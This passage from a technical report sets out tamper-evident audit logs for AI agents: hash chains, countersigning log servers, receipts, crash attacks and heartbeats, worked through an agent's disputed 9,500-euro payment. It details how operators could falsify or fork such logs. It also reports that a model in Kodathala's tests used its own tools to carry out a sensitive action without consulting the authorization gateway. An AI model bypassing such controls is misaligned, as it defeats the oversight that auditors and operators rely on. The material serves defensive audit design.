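| e3 | Agent pays 4,800 euros | c210 | 58be |
| e4 | Agent pays 9,500 euros | 58be | e94d |
| e5 | Session end | e94d | 07a6 |

A verifier recomputes the last column from the stored records and compares each result with the `prev_hash` in the next row. The final value, 07a6, is the chain head.

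Suppose a forger changes the amount in e4 to 950. The record now hashes to 1b83, but e5 still contains e94d, so the check fails at e5. A verifier who follows Sharif's steps finds no other mismatch, however long the log is, because the forger did not touch e5 and its hash would still match the `prev_hash` of a sixth event. Sharif writes that such a change invalidates all subsequent `prev_hash` values, and *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening tool for genome-editing plans that keeps a chained log, similarly states that it breaks every subsequent link. But the later values become wrong only if the forger tries to repair the mismatch. Writing 1b83 into e5 changes the hash of e5, so the sixth event needs a new `prev_hash` too, and so on to the end of the log.

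A single mismatch narrows the verifier's search to two neighbouring records. The hashes alone cannot show which of the two changed, but the client signatures can. If the signature on e4 fails and the one on e5 is valid, someone altered e4.

Deleting e4 puts e5 directly after e3. The verifier computes 58be from e3, finds e94d in e5 and reports a mismatch, even if the events have no sequence numbers.

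Swapping e3 and e4 causes three mismatches:

| New order | prev_hash in the record | Hash of the record now before it | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | null | none | Yes |
| e2 | 3a7f | 3a7f | Yes |
| e4 | 58be | c210 | No |
| e3 | c210 | e94d | No |
| e5 | e94d | 58be | No |

A forger might also insert a manager's approval between the two payments. Anyone can compute the hash of e3, so the false record can contain the correct one, but e4 still contains the hash of e3 instead of the hash of the approval. Inserting an old signed approval copied from another day causes the same mismatch, and the copy's own `prev_hash` is also wrong.

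Sharif lists crashes during writing and storage corruption as causes of a hash mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove forgery. The draft's verification procedure nevertheless flags every mismatch as tampering. Lawfully deleting personal data also breaks a link unless the format provides for such deletion.

### What the chain head fixes

An auditor who keeps only the head, 07a6, can later check all five events. If a log presented later has the same head, its last record must be identical to e5, because a forger cannot in practice find a different record with the same hash. Since e5 contains e94d, the record before it must be identical to e4 for the same reason. The same reasoning applies back to e1, whose null value shows that nothing came before it. The 32 bytes of a real head therefore fix the content, order and number of all the events, however many there are.

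Signed sequence numbers already reveal a gap between events 3 and 5, so the chain adds fairly little against a storage administrator without the key. It adds more against someone who has the key. If the client signs two versions of event 4, one for 9,500 euros and one for 950, either fits between e3 and e5 when the log has only sequence numbers, but with a chain only the version that hashes to e94d fits before e5. Once an auditor has noted the head 07a6, no new version of e4 that the operator signs will lead to it.

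A stored head also saves work. An auditor who checked the log as far as e3 and kept 58be only has to check the records after it. Sharif discourages verifying only the last few records unless a full check came first, because they can be valid even if earlier records were altered.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes an early form of hash chaining, designed to stop a time-stamping service from helping a customer backdate a document. The paper starts from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. In its scheme, a customer sends the service the hash of a document and gets back a signed, numbered certificate with the time. The certificate also contains the time, customer number and document hash from the previous certificate, and a hash of that certificate's own linking data. The service then tells the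 customer the identity of the next requester.

Anyone who doubts the certificate can contact the next customer, whose certificate must contain the disputed document's hash, and can keep checking customers in either direction for as long as seems worthwhile. The service could backdate a document only by adding its hash to later certificates it has already issued, and could postdate one only by using hashes from requests it has not yet received. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only possible fraud was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. They also noted that the limits the chain places on a document's date do not depend on signatures.

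Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and includes 2018 photographs of the then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

Agent logs use the hash links of the 1991 scheme but lack its customers, who held certificates and had no common reason to lie. Those certificates kept the service from changing its record undetected. In the purchasing agent's log, one client writes all five events. If one firm also stores them all, a challenger who follows the chain from e4 to e5 still depends on that firm for both records.

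### Falsifications that leave the chain intact

If a forger removes e4 and e5, the remaining events still verify. The `prev_hash` of e1 is still null, e2 still contains 3a7f and e3 still contains c210. These three events were the whole log at 10:00:10, and an honest verifier would have accepted them then. The same is true at any other point, so every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis on secure logging, calls detecting truncation one of the major difficulties in designing such schemes.

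The verifier needs a source outside the log to know where the log should end. BioFirewall's verification program accepts both a head and an event count for this purpose. The count alone is weaker, because a forger who can write new events can replace e4 and e5 with two harmless ones and keep the total at five. Used with the head, the count shows how many events are missing. Neither reveals the removal of events added after it was recorded. An auditor who noted the head at 10:00:10 has 58be, which matches the truncated log.

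A hash chain can't reveal a change to its last event, because no later event contains that event's hash. The 9,500-euro payment, e4, is the last event from 10:00:14 until the client writes e5 at 10:00:20. If e4 is unsigned, someone can edit it in those six seconds without breaking a link, and the client will probably then include the hash of the edited version in e5. If the client crashes before it writes e5, e4 remains the last event permanently. A signature on e4 makes these edits detectable unless the person making them has the key.

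Without signatures, a forger can change an event and then repair the chain. After changing e4 to 950 euros, the forger writes the event's new hash, 1b83, into e5 and gets a new head, 6d09, so every link is correct again. By Sharif's estimates, canonicalizing and hashing take about 0.11 milliseconds per record, so repairing a log of 17,600 events, as many as Hugging Face recovered after the July intrusion, would take about two seconds. A log without signatures can satisfy Sharif's draft but offers no protection against this kind of forgery.

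Both e4 and e5 need new signatures, so only people who can use the key can make the repair, and that includes the operator. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own release, where one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. They say their chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without privileges, but not a rewrite by someone with full control. A chain that uses a secret key would also detect tampering by intruders who can write to the storage but do not have the key. Kodathala (2026) likewise concedes that a privileged rewrite of the audit database in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls, is detectable only if somebody has anchored the chain head outside the system.

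The key holder can also keep two chains at once. In the split view described earlier, the finance department received all five events and the auditor received a version in which the session ended after e3. Chained, the two versions share e1 to e3 and then part:

```
finance:  e1 -> e2 -> e3 -> e4 (pays 9,500) -> e5 (session end)
auditor:  e1 -> e2 -> e3 -> x4 (session end)
```

Both e4 and x4 contain 58be, and both chains pass every check. As with the unchained log, only a reader who has both versions can expose the fork.

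The table shows what a signed chain reveals in three situations, assuming that every signature covers `prev_hash` and the verifier rejects unsigned events.

| Falsification | Storage administrator without the key | Operator with the key | Operator with the key, after the auditor has noted the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Deletion | Detected | Not detected | Detected |
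| Truncation | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Rewriting the whole log | Detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Backdating | Detected | Not detected | Detected only if the false time entered the log afterwards |
| Split view | Not detected if one reader gets a shorter log | Not detected | Not detected if the auditor's head came from the auditor's own version |
| Omission | Beyond the administrator's power | Not detected | Not detected |
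| Fabrication | Detected | Not detected | Detected only if the false event entered the log afterwards |

A hash chain records the order of events but not when they happened, so detecting backdating needs a further check. Sharif requires that timestamps never decrease from one event to the next, so the manager's backdated approval would fail if the firm appended it after e5. The firm would have to insert it before the payment and sign e4 and e5 again. This check won't catch a client whose clock is an hour slow, because its timestamps will be wrong but still in order.

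### Session-close records and crashes

A log can include a record that marks its end. Under Sharif's draft, every session should finish with a close record that contains a "session hash" and preferably the number of records and the duration. If e5 is the close record and gives a count of five, a log that stops after e3 is visibly unfinished.

The session hash adds little to the chain. For the purchasing agent, the client would compute it by joining the hashes of e1 to e4 and hashing the result, but the `prev_hash` in e5 already commits to those four events. The session hash also leaves out e5, which holds the record count and duration, because a record cannot contain its own hash. Sharif recommends storing session hashes in a separate append-only system. Storing the hash of the complete close record, 07a6, there instead would take no more space and would commit to all five events.

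A forger who has cut off e4 and e5 can leave the log without a close record, so that it looks like a crash, or write a new close record after e3 with a count of four. On a signed log, imitating a crash is easier because writing a new close record requires the key.

An ordinary crash removes the latest events because programs and operating systems keep new data in temporary memory before writing it to disk, and a power failure erases that memory. A crash can also damage older data. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, explain that replacing a stored value involves writing the new one and deleting the old one, and that the operating system may reverse these steps. A crash between them then leaves neither value. In an adaptive crash attack, which Blass and Noubir introduced in 2017, an intruder alters the log and immediately crashes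 the machine so that the loss looks ordinary. Blass and Noubir showed that all secure logging systems at the time were vulnerable to this attack. Avizheh and colleagues propose a defence that uses keys that change as the log grows.

Their model includes the largest number of events that a normal crash can lose on a given system, which is useful without any new cryptography. If that number is ten and the bank's statement shows forty payments after the last logged event, a normal crash cannot explain all the missing events. The number doesn't help in the example, where only the payment and the session end are missing, because almost any system could lose two events in a crash.

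The client can reduce that number by changing when it writes. For high-risk AI systems, Sharif requires a record of the authorization before any payment and a record of the outcome afterwards. If the client also saves the first record to disk before it contacts the bank, an accidental crash can lose the record of the outcome but not the authorization. A payment on the bank statement with no authorization in the log would then be hard to blame on a power cut. However, Sharif allows agents that take more than 1,000 actions a second to collect records and compute the hashes later, which leaves more events exposed at any moment.

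Crash recovery can hide deleted events. Sharif calls a session without a close record "orphaned" and recommends that a monitoring system add a synthetic one, marked as a failure with "crash_recovery" as its trigger. An agent that resumes after a crash must insert an error record to document the gap. Suppose a forger deletes e4 and e5 and then restarts the client. The recovery record contains 58be, the hash of e3, and later events continue from there, so the hashes all match. The verifier sees a documented gap but cannot tell whether the missing events were lost in a crash or deleted. The draft also doesn't specify which key signs a synthetic close record. If the monitoring system uses the client's key, only the crash label distinguishes its record from the client's own statement that the session ended there.

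### A test with injected attacks

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what a hash chain detects by attacking their own log. They built a recorder for AI agents in about 1,500 lines of Python and ran it in five configurations, each adding one layer to the last. The first was plain JSON logging, and the next four added structured events, a SHA-256 hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and a public anchor. A Merkle tree condenses a batch of events into one hash, which the anchor publishes on a blockchain.

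The test log contained 10,000 synthetic events. The researchers injected each of four attacks at ten positions, eight spread through the log and the other two at the last two events. Editing changed an event's content, deletion removed an event, and reordering swapped an event with its neighbour. The fourth attack, a fork, created a second history that shared its beginning with the original.

| Configuration | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Swaps detected | Forks detected |
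|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With public anchor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The results agree with the worked example. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, and it detected every swap because a swap always breaks a link.

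The 90 per cent figure means that attacks were detected at nine of the ten positions tested, so it depends on which positions the researchers chose. Attacking every event in turn would have given 9,999 detections out of 10,000. The researchers put two of the ten tests at the end of the chain because it is weakest there, which is a sensible way to find a gap but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the detection rate.

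The injected attacks were also fairly mild. If the attacker had recomputed the later hashes after an edit, the unsigned chain would have caught nothing, so its 90 per cent score implies that the attacker did not. The Merkle trees have the same weakness until someone publishes their hashes, because an attacker who controls the machine can recompute the trees too. Their perfect scores for edits, deletions and swaps apply to an attacker who changes the log but not the stored tree.

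The Merkle trees protected the final event because the 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last batch was complete. In a log of 10,050 events, the last fifty would not yet have a tree, and the purchasing agent's five-event session would have none unless the software also closed partial batches. Deleting a whole batch from the end would again leave a valid shorter log, at least if the batch's hash was not yet public. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that detecting the loss of a log's ending after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

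The researchers checked for forks differently, by comparing the forked branch with the published hashes of the original, because each branch is valid on its own. A verifier with one log and no published hash would have detected none of the forks, as the other rows show.

Chaining added little overhead. The median time per event rose from 6 microseconds for structured events to 48 with the chain. The results list about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event as totals for the full system. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase was about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The abstract incorrectly presents the totals as the increase.

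The researchers planted the attacks in their own system and ran the detection test only once, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism works as designed. It doesn't measure how often anyone tampers with real agent logs, or how many of those attempts a chain would reveal. The researchers also recorded 38 events from real coding agents, but used them only to measure speed.

### Parallel tool calls and sub-agents

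A hash chain records events in a single sequence, but agents often do several things at once. In the Flight Recorder's synthetic workload, about 15 per cent of events ran concurrently, in groups of two or three. If two parts of a client finish at the same moment, they may both read 58be as the latest hash and each write a record containing it. This accidentally forks the log, and a verifier cannot distinguish the fork from a deliberate one.

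The Flight Recorder prevents this by passing all events through a single writer, which numbers each one and adds it to the chain. The chain therefore shows the order in which the writer received the events. If the agent had sent both payments at once, e3 might come first only because the bank answered that call sooner. An optional label marks events that ran at the same time, so that an investigator doesn't mistake one for the cause of the next.

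Sub-agents need their own chains. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, which works for minutes or hours and may belong to a different company. Sharif forbids branches within a session and gives each parallel path a separate session. A delegation record in the parent's log must reference that session.

Suppose the purchasing agent itself pays the approved supplier but delegates the 9,500-euro payment to a sub-agent. Its log records the delegation as d4 and later the result as r5. In the sub-agent's session, s1 records the start, s2 the payment and s3 the end.

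```
purchasing agent   e1 -> e2 -> e3 -> d4 ------------------> r5 -> e6

\                  /
sub-agent                               s1 -> s2 -> s3 --
```

The strength of the link between the chains depends on what each record contains. Under Sharif's draft, d4 refers to the sub-agent's session by its identifier. If the firm deletes the sub-agent's entire log, the auditor finds a reference to a missing session and can ask for it. But the identifier does not depend on the session's content, so someone with the sub-agent's key could replace all three of its records under the same identifier, and d4 would still be correct. The draft's list of delegation fields also has no field for the identifier, so each developer will have to add one.

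Bindschaedler and colleagues link in the other direction. The sub-agent's record contains the parent event's hash, the requesting agent's identity and the scope of the authority the sub-agent received. Once s1 contains the hash of d4, the purchasing firm cannot alter d4 or anything before it without contradicting the sub-agent's log. If another company runs the sub-agent, the firm has in effect given an outsider a copy of its chain head. If the firm runs both agents, it can rewrite both logs.

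The parent cannot put the hash of the sub-agent's work into d4, because that work doesn't exist yet. When the sub-agent reports back, the parent can put the hash of s3 into r5, though neither format requires it to. Doing so would commit the parent's log to the sub-agent's whole session.

With links in both directions, an auditor knows that e1 to d4 came before s1 and that s3 came before r5. The hashes do not determine the order of anything else. If the purchasing agent had read another invoice between d4 and r5, the auditor could not tell from the chains whether it did so before or after the payment. Timestamps give only a rough order, since the two agents may use different clocks. Sharif requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, so two clocks within that limit can still differ by up to 200 milliseconds.

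Following these links by hand is slow, but consistent fields make it easier. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a destructive action in a synthetic log and asked whether one agent had delegated it to another. Searching the plain log for the word "delegation" returned 13 events, only one of them relevant, while searching the delegation field returned just that one. They wrote the questions and planted the failures themselves, so the result illustrates how such fields can be used more than it measures their value.

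The search also depends on the delegation being in the log. If the client never writes d4, the purchasing agent's chain and the sub-agent's chain are both still valid. An auditor who receives only the purchasing agent's chain cannot tell from it that the sub-agent's chain exists.

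## What the server's countersignature adds

A hash chain protects a log from the operator only after someone else has recorded the chain head. A countersigning log server records it after every event. When the purchasing agent's client records e4, the 9,500-euro payment to an unapproved account, it sends the signed event to the server, which adds its own signature. To change e4 the next day, the firm would need new signatures from both the server and its own client.

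### Countersignatures, second signatures and timestamps

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* (Schaad, 2022), also known as RFC 9338, specifies countersignatures for COSE, a standard format for signing and encrypting compact binary data. It defines a countersignature as a second signature that confirms the first, and gives the example of a notary who signs a document to witness that someone else has signed it.

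A countersignature differs from an ordinary second signature, and from a timestamp, in what it covers:

```
second signature:  Sign(server key, event)
countersignature:  Sign(server key, event + client's signature)
timestamp token:   Sign(authority's key, hash + time + serial number)
```

The server's countersignature covers the client's signature, so it shows that the client's signature already existed. A server signature on the event alone wouldn't show this, because the server could have made it before the client signed. In an earlier version of COSE, countersignatures on single-signer messages didn't cover the first signature, so they were only second signatures on the same content. Schaad corrected this by including the first signature.

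In 2022, COSE had no standard field for the time of a countersignature. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) has since defined fields for tokens from a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001; RFC 3161) specifies how such an authority works. The authority receives a hash, adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result. It must not examine the hash beyond checking its type and length, and the token must not identify the requester.

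These rules protect the requester's privacy, but they also prevent the authority from noticing a conflict. The firm could obtain genuine tokens on Monday for two versions of e4, one for 9,500 euros and one for 950, and decide later which to show. A log server prevents this by storing the current chain head and accepting only one event after it.

### The protocol

Before the session, the firm registers the client's public key with the server. After e3, the server holds the chain head 58be and expects event number 4. It then handles e4 as follows:

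1. The client writes e4 with sequence number 4 and `prev_hash` 58be, signs it, saves it to disk and sends it to the server.
2. The server checks the signature against the registered public key.
3. The server checks that the sequence number is 4 and that `prev_hash` matches the head it holds.
4. The server signs the event, the client's signature, its own time and the event's position in the firm's log.
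5. The server saves the event and the countersignature, changes the head to e94d and expects number 5 next.
6. The server returns a log receipt.
7. The client checks the receipt and keeps it.

The receipt might look like this:

```
{
  "log": "log.example/purchasing-firm",
  "session": "s-0914",
  "seq": 4,
  "position": 2104,
  "event_hash": "e94d",
  "server_time": "2026-09-14T10:00:14.300Z",
  "server_signature": "71c0...5a"
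}
```

The event hash covers the complete record, including the client's signature, so the receipt doesn't have to repeat them. The position counts events across all the firm's sessions, so if someone removes a whole session from the log, the positions will have a gap. Sequence numbers that restart in each session would not reveal the removal.

The server has to carry out steps 3 to 5 as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two versions of event 4 that arrived together could both pass the check before either changed the head. The server also has to save the event before it returns the receipt, or a crash could leave the client with a receipt for an event the server has lost.

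The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a similar procedure. SCITT is an architecture for registering signed statements with an outside service. The operator signs a record of each consequential action, and an independent "evidence custodian" checks that the record continues the chain before admitting it. The custodian then issues a receipt. The *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), which supplies the draft's record format, defines a receipt as a signed confirmation of the record's chain position and integrity.

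Emirdag's record also has a field for the time of admission, which stays empty until the custodian admits the record. But the operator's signature already covers that field, so filling it in would invalidate the signature. The custodian's time belongs in the receipt instead.

If the connection fails after step 5, the client can't determine whether the server has e4. It should resend exactly the same bytes, and the server should match the hash and return the original receipt. If the client signed e4 again, the record would normally have a different hash, because ECDSA normally uses a new random number for each signature. The server would then reject the record as a second event 4. The client saves the signed event before sending it so that it can resend the same bytes.

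### What the operator can no longer change

Suppose the firm decides on Tuesday to change the amount in e4 to 950 euros. It has the client's key, so it can sign new versions of e4 and e5 that form a valid chain. The server will not countersign them, because it has already accepted events 4 and 5. A verifier who requires a countersignature on every event will reject the new versions.

The verifier has to know in advance that the log requires countersignatures. COSE stores a countersignature outside the part of the message that the client signed, because the server adds it after the client signs. Anyone can therefore remove it without invalidating the client's signature, and the result looks like an event from a log that never used countersignatures.

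Backdating becomes difficult for the same reason. The firm cannot insert Tuesday's approval into Monday's session before the payment, because the server already has a different event in that place. It can submit the approval in a new session with Monday's date, but the receipt will show Tuesday's time. The server could also refuse events with old timestamps, as Kodathala's authorization gateway does with user messages, using a default window of 300 seconds. But this rule would also reject legitimate log events delayed by a network failure, so the server may do better to accept late events and let the verifier compare each event's timestamp with the time on its receipt.

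The firm also cannot get the server to accept a second version of the session with the session end straight after e3. Event 4 in that version has the right `prev_hash`, 58be, but the server's head is now e94d.

However, the firm could submit both versions on Monday under different session identifiers, or send each to a different log server. Every event in both would have a valid countersignature. To rule this out, the auditor has to know which server the firm uses and get its complete list of sessions. The firm would then have to explain why one agent appears in two sessions that overlap in time and contain the same 4,800-euro payment.

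Receipts also protect the client against the server. If the server later delivers a log that ends after e3, the client can present the receipt for e4, in which the server confirmed that position 2104 contains an event with hash e94d. With its own copy of e4, the client can also prove what the missing event contained. Anyone with the server's public key can check the receipt and see that the log is incomplete, but the receipt does not show whether the server's staff deleted e4 or lost it in a disk failure.

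This only works if the holder of the receipt wants e4 to be known. A firm that wants to hide the payment can throw the receipt away. A server that wants to suppress e4 can also accept it and never issue a receipt, which leaves the client with no proof that it sent e4. Outside witnesses can make it easier to catch a dishonest server without the client's help.

### The earliest and latest time of an event

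The receipt for e4 shows that the event existed by 10:00:14.3 on the server's clock, but not how much earlier the client created it. The firm could have prepared and signed the whole session on Sunday and submitted the events one by one on Monday, and the hash links would not reveal this.

The client can also prove an earliest time by putting the server's latest receipt inside the next event before signing it. Nobody without the server's private key can predict the signature in the receipt for e3, which has the time 10:00:09.3. If e4 contains that receipt, the client must have signed e4 after the server issued it:

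```
receipt for e3        client signs e4        receipt for e4
10:00:09.3      <                      <     10:00:14.3
```

Both limits come from the same clock. If that clock is an hour slow, both limits are an hour too early, but the five-second interval between them is still correct.

Suppose a manager signs approvals on a separate device, and the firm wants to show that the manager did not sign them in advance. If an approval contains the receipt for e2, the record of the agent reading the invoice, the manager must have signed that approval after the server countersigned e2.

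The interval bounds when the client wrote the record, not when it made the payment. A client could pay at 09:50 and write the event at 10:00:14, and both limits would still be correct. The interval also grows when the agent is idle. If three hours pass between e3 and e4, the earliest and latest times for e4 are three hours apart, unless the client requests a fresh receipt just before it signs.

Timestamp tokens can provide the same two limits on the signing time, and Birkholz and colleagues define a separate field for each. A token obtained after signing covers the finished signature and sets the latest time. They compare this token to a countersignature by the timestamping authority. A token obtained before signing covers the content, is included in the signed part of the message, and sets the earliest time.

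A verifier who mistakes the time on a content's timestamp token for the time of signing might accept a forged signature. A thief could sign with a stolen key after its owner had revoked it, then attach an old token for the same content so that the signature appears to predate the revocation.

A token's time also has a margin of error. If the authority states an accuracy of one second, a token with the time 10:00:14.3 could date from any moment between 10:00:13.3 and 10:00:15.3. According to Adams and colleagues, two ordinary tokens show which came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their margins, here two seconds. An authority can choose to promise that its tokens' times will always be in the right order. A log server's position numbers give the order even when two events arrive in the same millisecond.

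### False events, missing events and control of the server

The server checks the signature, the sequence number and the previous hash, so a signed event with a false amount passes, as does a session from which the client has omitted e4. Emirdag's draft says that its evidence shows what the operator recorded, not whether the action was correct.

The same draft requires that omissions be detectable, and it lists a complete sequence among the conditions for admission. But the operator's own software assigns the sequence numbers, so the custodian can detect when a numbered event is missing but cannot detect a payment that the operator never numbered.

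The server may not see what the event contains. In Emirdag's format, the custodian can check the chain from a header without reading the rest of the record. A client could also encrypt its events before sending them. Schaad warns that a countersignature on encrypted data attests only to the encrypted data, and that someone can construct data that decrypts to different messages depending on the key. A dishonest firm could thus get one countersignature for an e4 that reads 9,500 euros with one key and 950 with another. Requiring the client to include a hash of the unencrypted event in the part that the server signs would prevent this.

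The value of the countersignature depends heavily on who runs the server. Suppose an intruder takes over the client at 10:05 and obtains its signing key. The intruder can submit false events until the firm revokes the key, but cannot change e4 on a server they have not broken into. This protection works even if the firm runs the server itself, as long as the server is on a separate machine with separate passwords.

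The countersignature does not protect against a firm that controls both keys, because the firm can reset the server and countersign a new version of Monday's log. Emirdag therefore requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Sharif recommends that someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, control an append-only copy of the log, and that this copy be compared regularly with the searchable one, for example hourly or daily. A compliance team usually reports to the same management as the operator, so it offers more protection against a dishonest administrator than against the firm's leadership.

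The table assumes that the verifier gets the log from the server and rejects events without a countersignature.

| Falsification | Forger controls the client and its key | Forger controls the client and the log server |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Detected once the server has the event | Not detected |
| Deletion | Detected once the server has the event | Not detected |
| Truncation | Detected for events the server has received | Not detected |
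| Rewriting the whole log | Detected | Not detected |
| Backdating | Detected if the event's time and the server's time differ clearly | Not detected |
| Split view | Prevented within one session; otherwise detected only if the verifier checks all sessions on all the servers used | Not detected |
| Omission | Not detected | Not detected |
| Fabrication | Not detected if the client submits the false event at the claimed time | Not detected |

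### Events queued offline

A client that loses its connection to the server can store events locally and send them later. Suppose the connection fails at 09:58 and returns at 15:00. The agent can still reach the bank by another route, so it makes both payments at about 10:00, and the client queues five events. The bank queries the 9,500-euro payment at 14:00.

The firm now has an hour to change the amount in e4 or add a manager's approval before the payment. It signs the new chain and submits it at 15:00. The server has no record of the old chain, so its checks pass. They would also pass if the firm deleted e4 from the queue and renumbered the session end. The client's signatures protect the queue only from people who cannot use the client's key.

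The receipts still show that the events arrived late. Even if the first queued event contains a receipt from 09:58, the server's evidence only places all five between 09:58 and 15:00. A verifier can list and examine every event whose stated time is much earlier than its receipt. A firm that knows this might still prefer a network failure to a countersigned e4, so the auditor should also ask how often such failures occur and whether they coincide with disputed payments.

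If the client cannot reach the log server but can reach another provider, it can get a timestamp token for the chain head there. One token on the head covers all the events before it. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds for hashing and signing a record, and recommends batching the requests. The token would prevent the firm from inventing a history at 14:00 and passing it off as one from 10:01. But the firm could have obtained tokens for several histories at 10:01, since the provider does not check whether the histories conflict.

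### Recording before and after the action

So far, the client has written e4 after the payment. The event can then include the bank's answer, but a crash or an intruder could stop the client from ever writing it. The two records that Sharif requires for high-risk systems, one before the payment and one after, close this gap. With a log server, the sequence looks like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
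| 10:00:13.0 | The client signs event 4, "about to pay 9,500 euros to ACCT-7731" |
| 10:00:13.2 | The log server returns a receipt |
| 10:00:13.3 | The client sends the payment request |
| 10:00:13.6 | The bank makes the payment |
| 10:00:14.0 | The client signs event 5, with the bank's answer |
| 10:00:14.3 | The log server returns a receipt |

Under Sharif's draft, the recording software labels every record as written before, during or after the action. A refusal must have the "before" label, because a refusal logged only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action. But the software chooses the label, so it could put "before" on a record it wrote later. That would violate the draft, and nobody could detect it by checking the record alone.

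A log receipt provides better evidence. If the receipt for event 4 gives the time as 10:00:13.2 and the bank's statement gives the time of the payment as 10:00:13.6, the record came first, provided the two clocks agree to within 0.4 seconds. If the bank refused every request that did not include a valid log receipt for that payment, the order would not depend on clocks.

The earlier record also has to identify the action precisely. In Sharif's example of a 500-pound payment, the approval written beforehand contains the amount and the name of a policy, but not the recipient or a hash of the payment details. The later payment record refers back to this approval, but the same approval would fit a 500-pound payment to any account. IETF's *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), another draft for agent records, avoids this problem by including a hash of the request's exact bytes in the authorization.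 It pairs each authorization with a closure record.

If the log contains event 4 but no event 5, the auditor cannot tell what happened to the payment, and even an honest client may not know. The client may have crashed before sending it, the bank may have refused it, or the firm may have hidden a successful result.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how such uncertainty can lead to overspending. Two agents, A and B, are each allowed one payment. B makes its payment, and A sends a payment request but doesn't receive the reply. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and releases A's unused allowance, which B spends. A's original payment then goes through, so the agents make three payments with authority for two. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the amount reserved until it receives authenticated evidence of the outcome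 or permanently writes the amount off. An auditor should likewise treat event 4 without event 5 as a question to put to the bank, not as a failed payment.

### Waiting for the receipt

Recording e4 first helps only if the record leaves the client's control before the payment. The client can wait for the receipt before contacting the bank, or send the event and pay immediately.

If the agent waits, an intruder who takes over the client after the payment cannot erase the record of the intention to pay, because the server already has it. But the agent then stops whenever the log server does, and a slow server delays it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested how fast *NovaFabric*, the research system for sealing records of agent runs, could receive records from 314 machines in ten regions. It lost none, but it never handled more than 61.6 requests a second. The slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least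 26.8 seconds, which is longer than the purchasing agent's whole 20-second session.

That test involved records of whole runs, so it does not measure how long it takes to countersign a single event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the limit to worker processes that handled requests one at a time. A countersigning server faces a similar constraint within each chain, because it must accept events in order, but it can process different chains in parallel. The calculations are quick. In Kodathala's tests, the gateway's decision whether to allow a call added at most 0.03 milliseconds. That gateway logs each decision before returning it, and returns it before the tool runs.

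If the client does not wait for each receipt, an outage does not stop the agent, but recent events may be lost. Limiting this loss is easier than preventing it; the client could, for example, stop whenever ten events lack receipts. After a crash, an auditor would then know that at most ten signed events had failed to reach the server, provided the client had followed the rule.

An operator can also make the client wait only before actions that matter. Emirdag's draft requires records for actions that transfer value, create or change contracts, access regulated data, affect people's rights or make hard-to-undo changes in outside systems. With a similar rule for waiting, the agent could read the invoice during an outage but could not make either payment.

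Zhu and Wang's work suggests a less strict arrangement. In their system, a disconnected agent can spend only from an allowance that nobody else can use. They prove that disconnected agents cannot safely share an allowance, because one agent cannot tell whether another has already spent it. If the firm allotted the purchasing agent 5,000 euros for outages, the 4,800-euro payment could go ahead, but the 9,500-euro payment would have to wait. The allowance would limit how much the agent could pay without a receipt, but the records of those payments could still be altered until the server received them.

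If the agent waits for the log server's receipt before making a payment, an attacker can stop the firm's payments by flooding the server with traffic. If it doesn't wait, an attacker can cut the connection to the server and then cause a payment that has no receipt.

Waiting also assumes that the agent has no other way to act. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their own file, command-line and web tools left on beside the gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway. Similarly, an agent whose command line can reach the bank directly could make a payment without the log server's receipt, even if the payment tool requires one.

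### Heartbeats and sequence gaps

If a server receives no events, the agent may be idle, the client may have crashed or someone may have cut the connection. Heartbeats help distinguish these cases. They are small signed events that the client sends at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. Each includes the next sequence number and the previous event's hash.

Suppose the purchasing agent's client sends a heartbeat every two seconds, and someone disconnects it just after e3, at 10:00:10. The server detects a missing heartbeat by about 10:00:12. If the client returns an hour later with a log in which the session ended normally at 10:00:11, the auditor can see that the server received no session end at that time. A bank statement with a payment at 10:00:14 would show that the agent, or someone with its access, was active after the client stopped sending heartbeats. With one heartbeat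 a minute, the server might not have detected the disconnection during this twenty-second session. The server also returns a fresh receipt for each heartbeat, which the client can include in its next event to narrow the time limits during idle periods.

Regular heartbeats show that a program with the signing key was running and connected, but not that it recorded everything. A dishonest client can send every heartbeat on time and still leave a payment out of the log.

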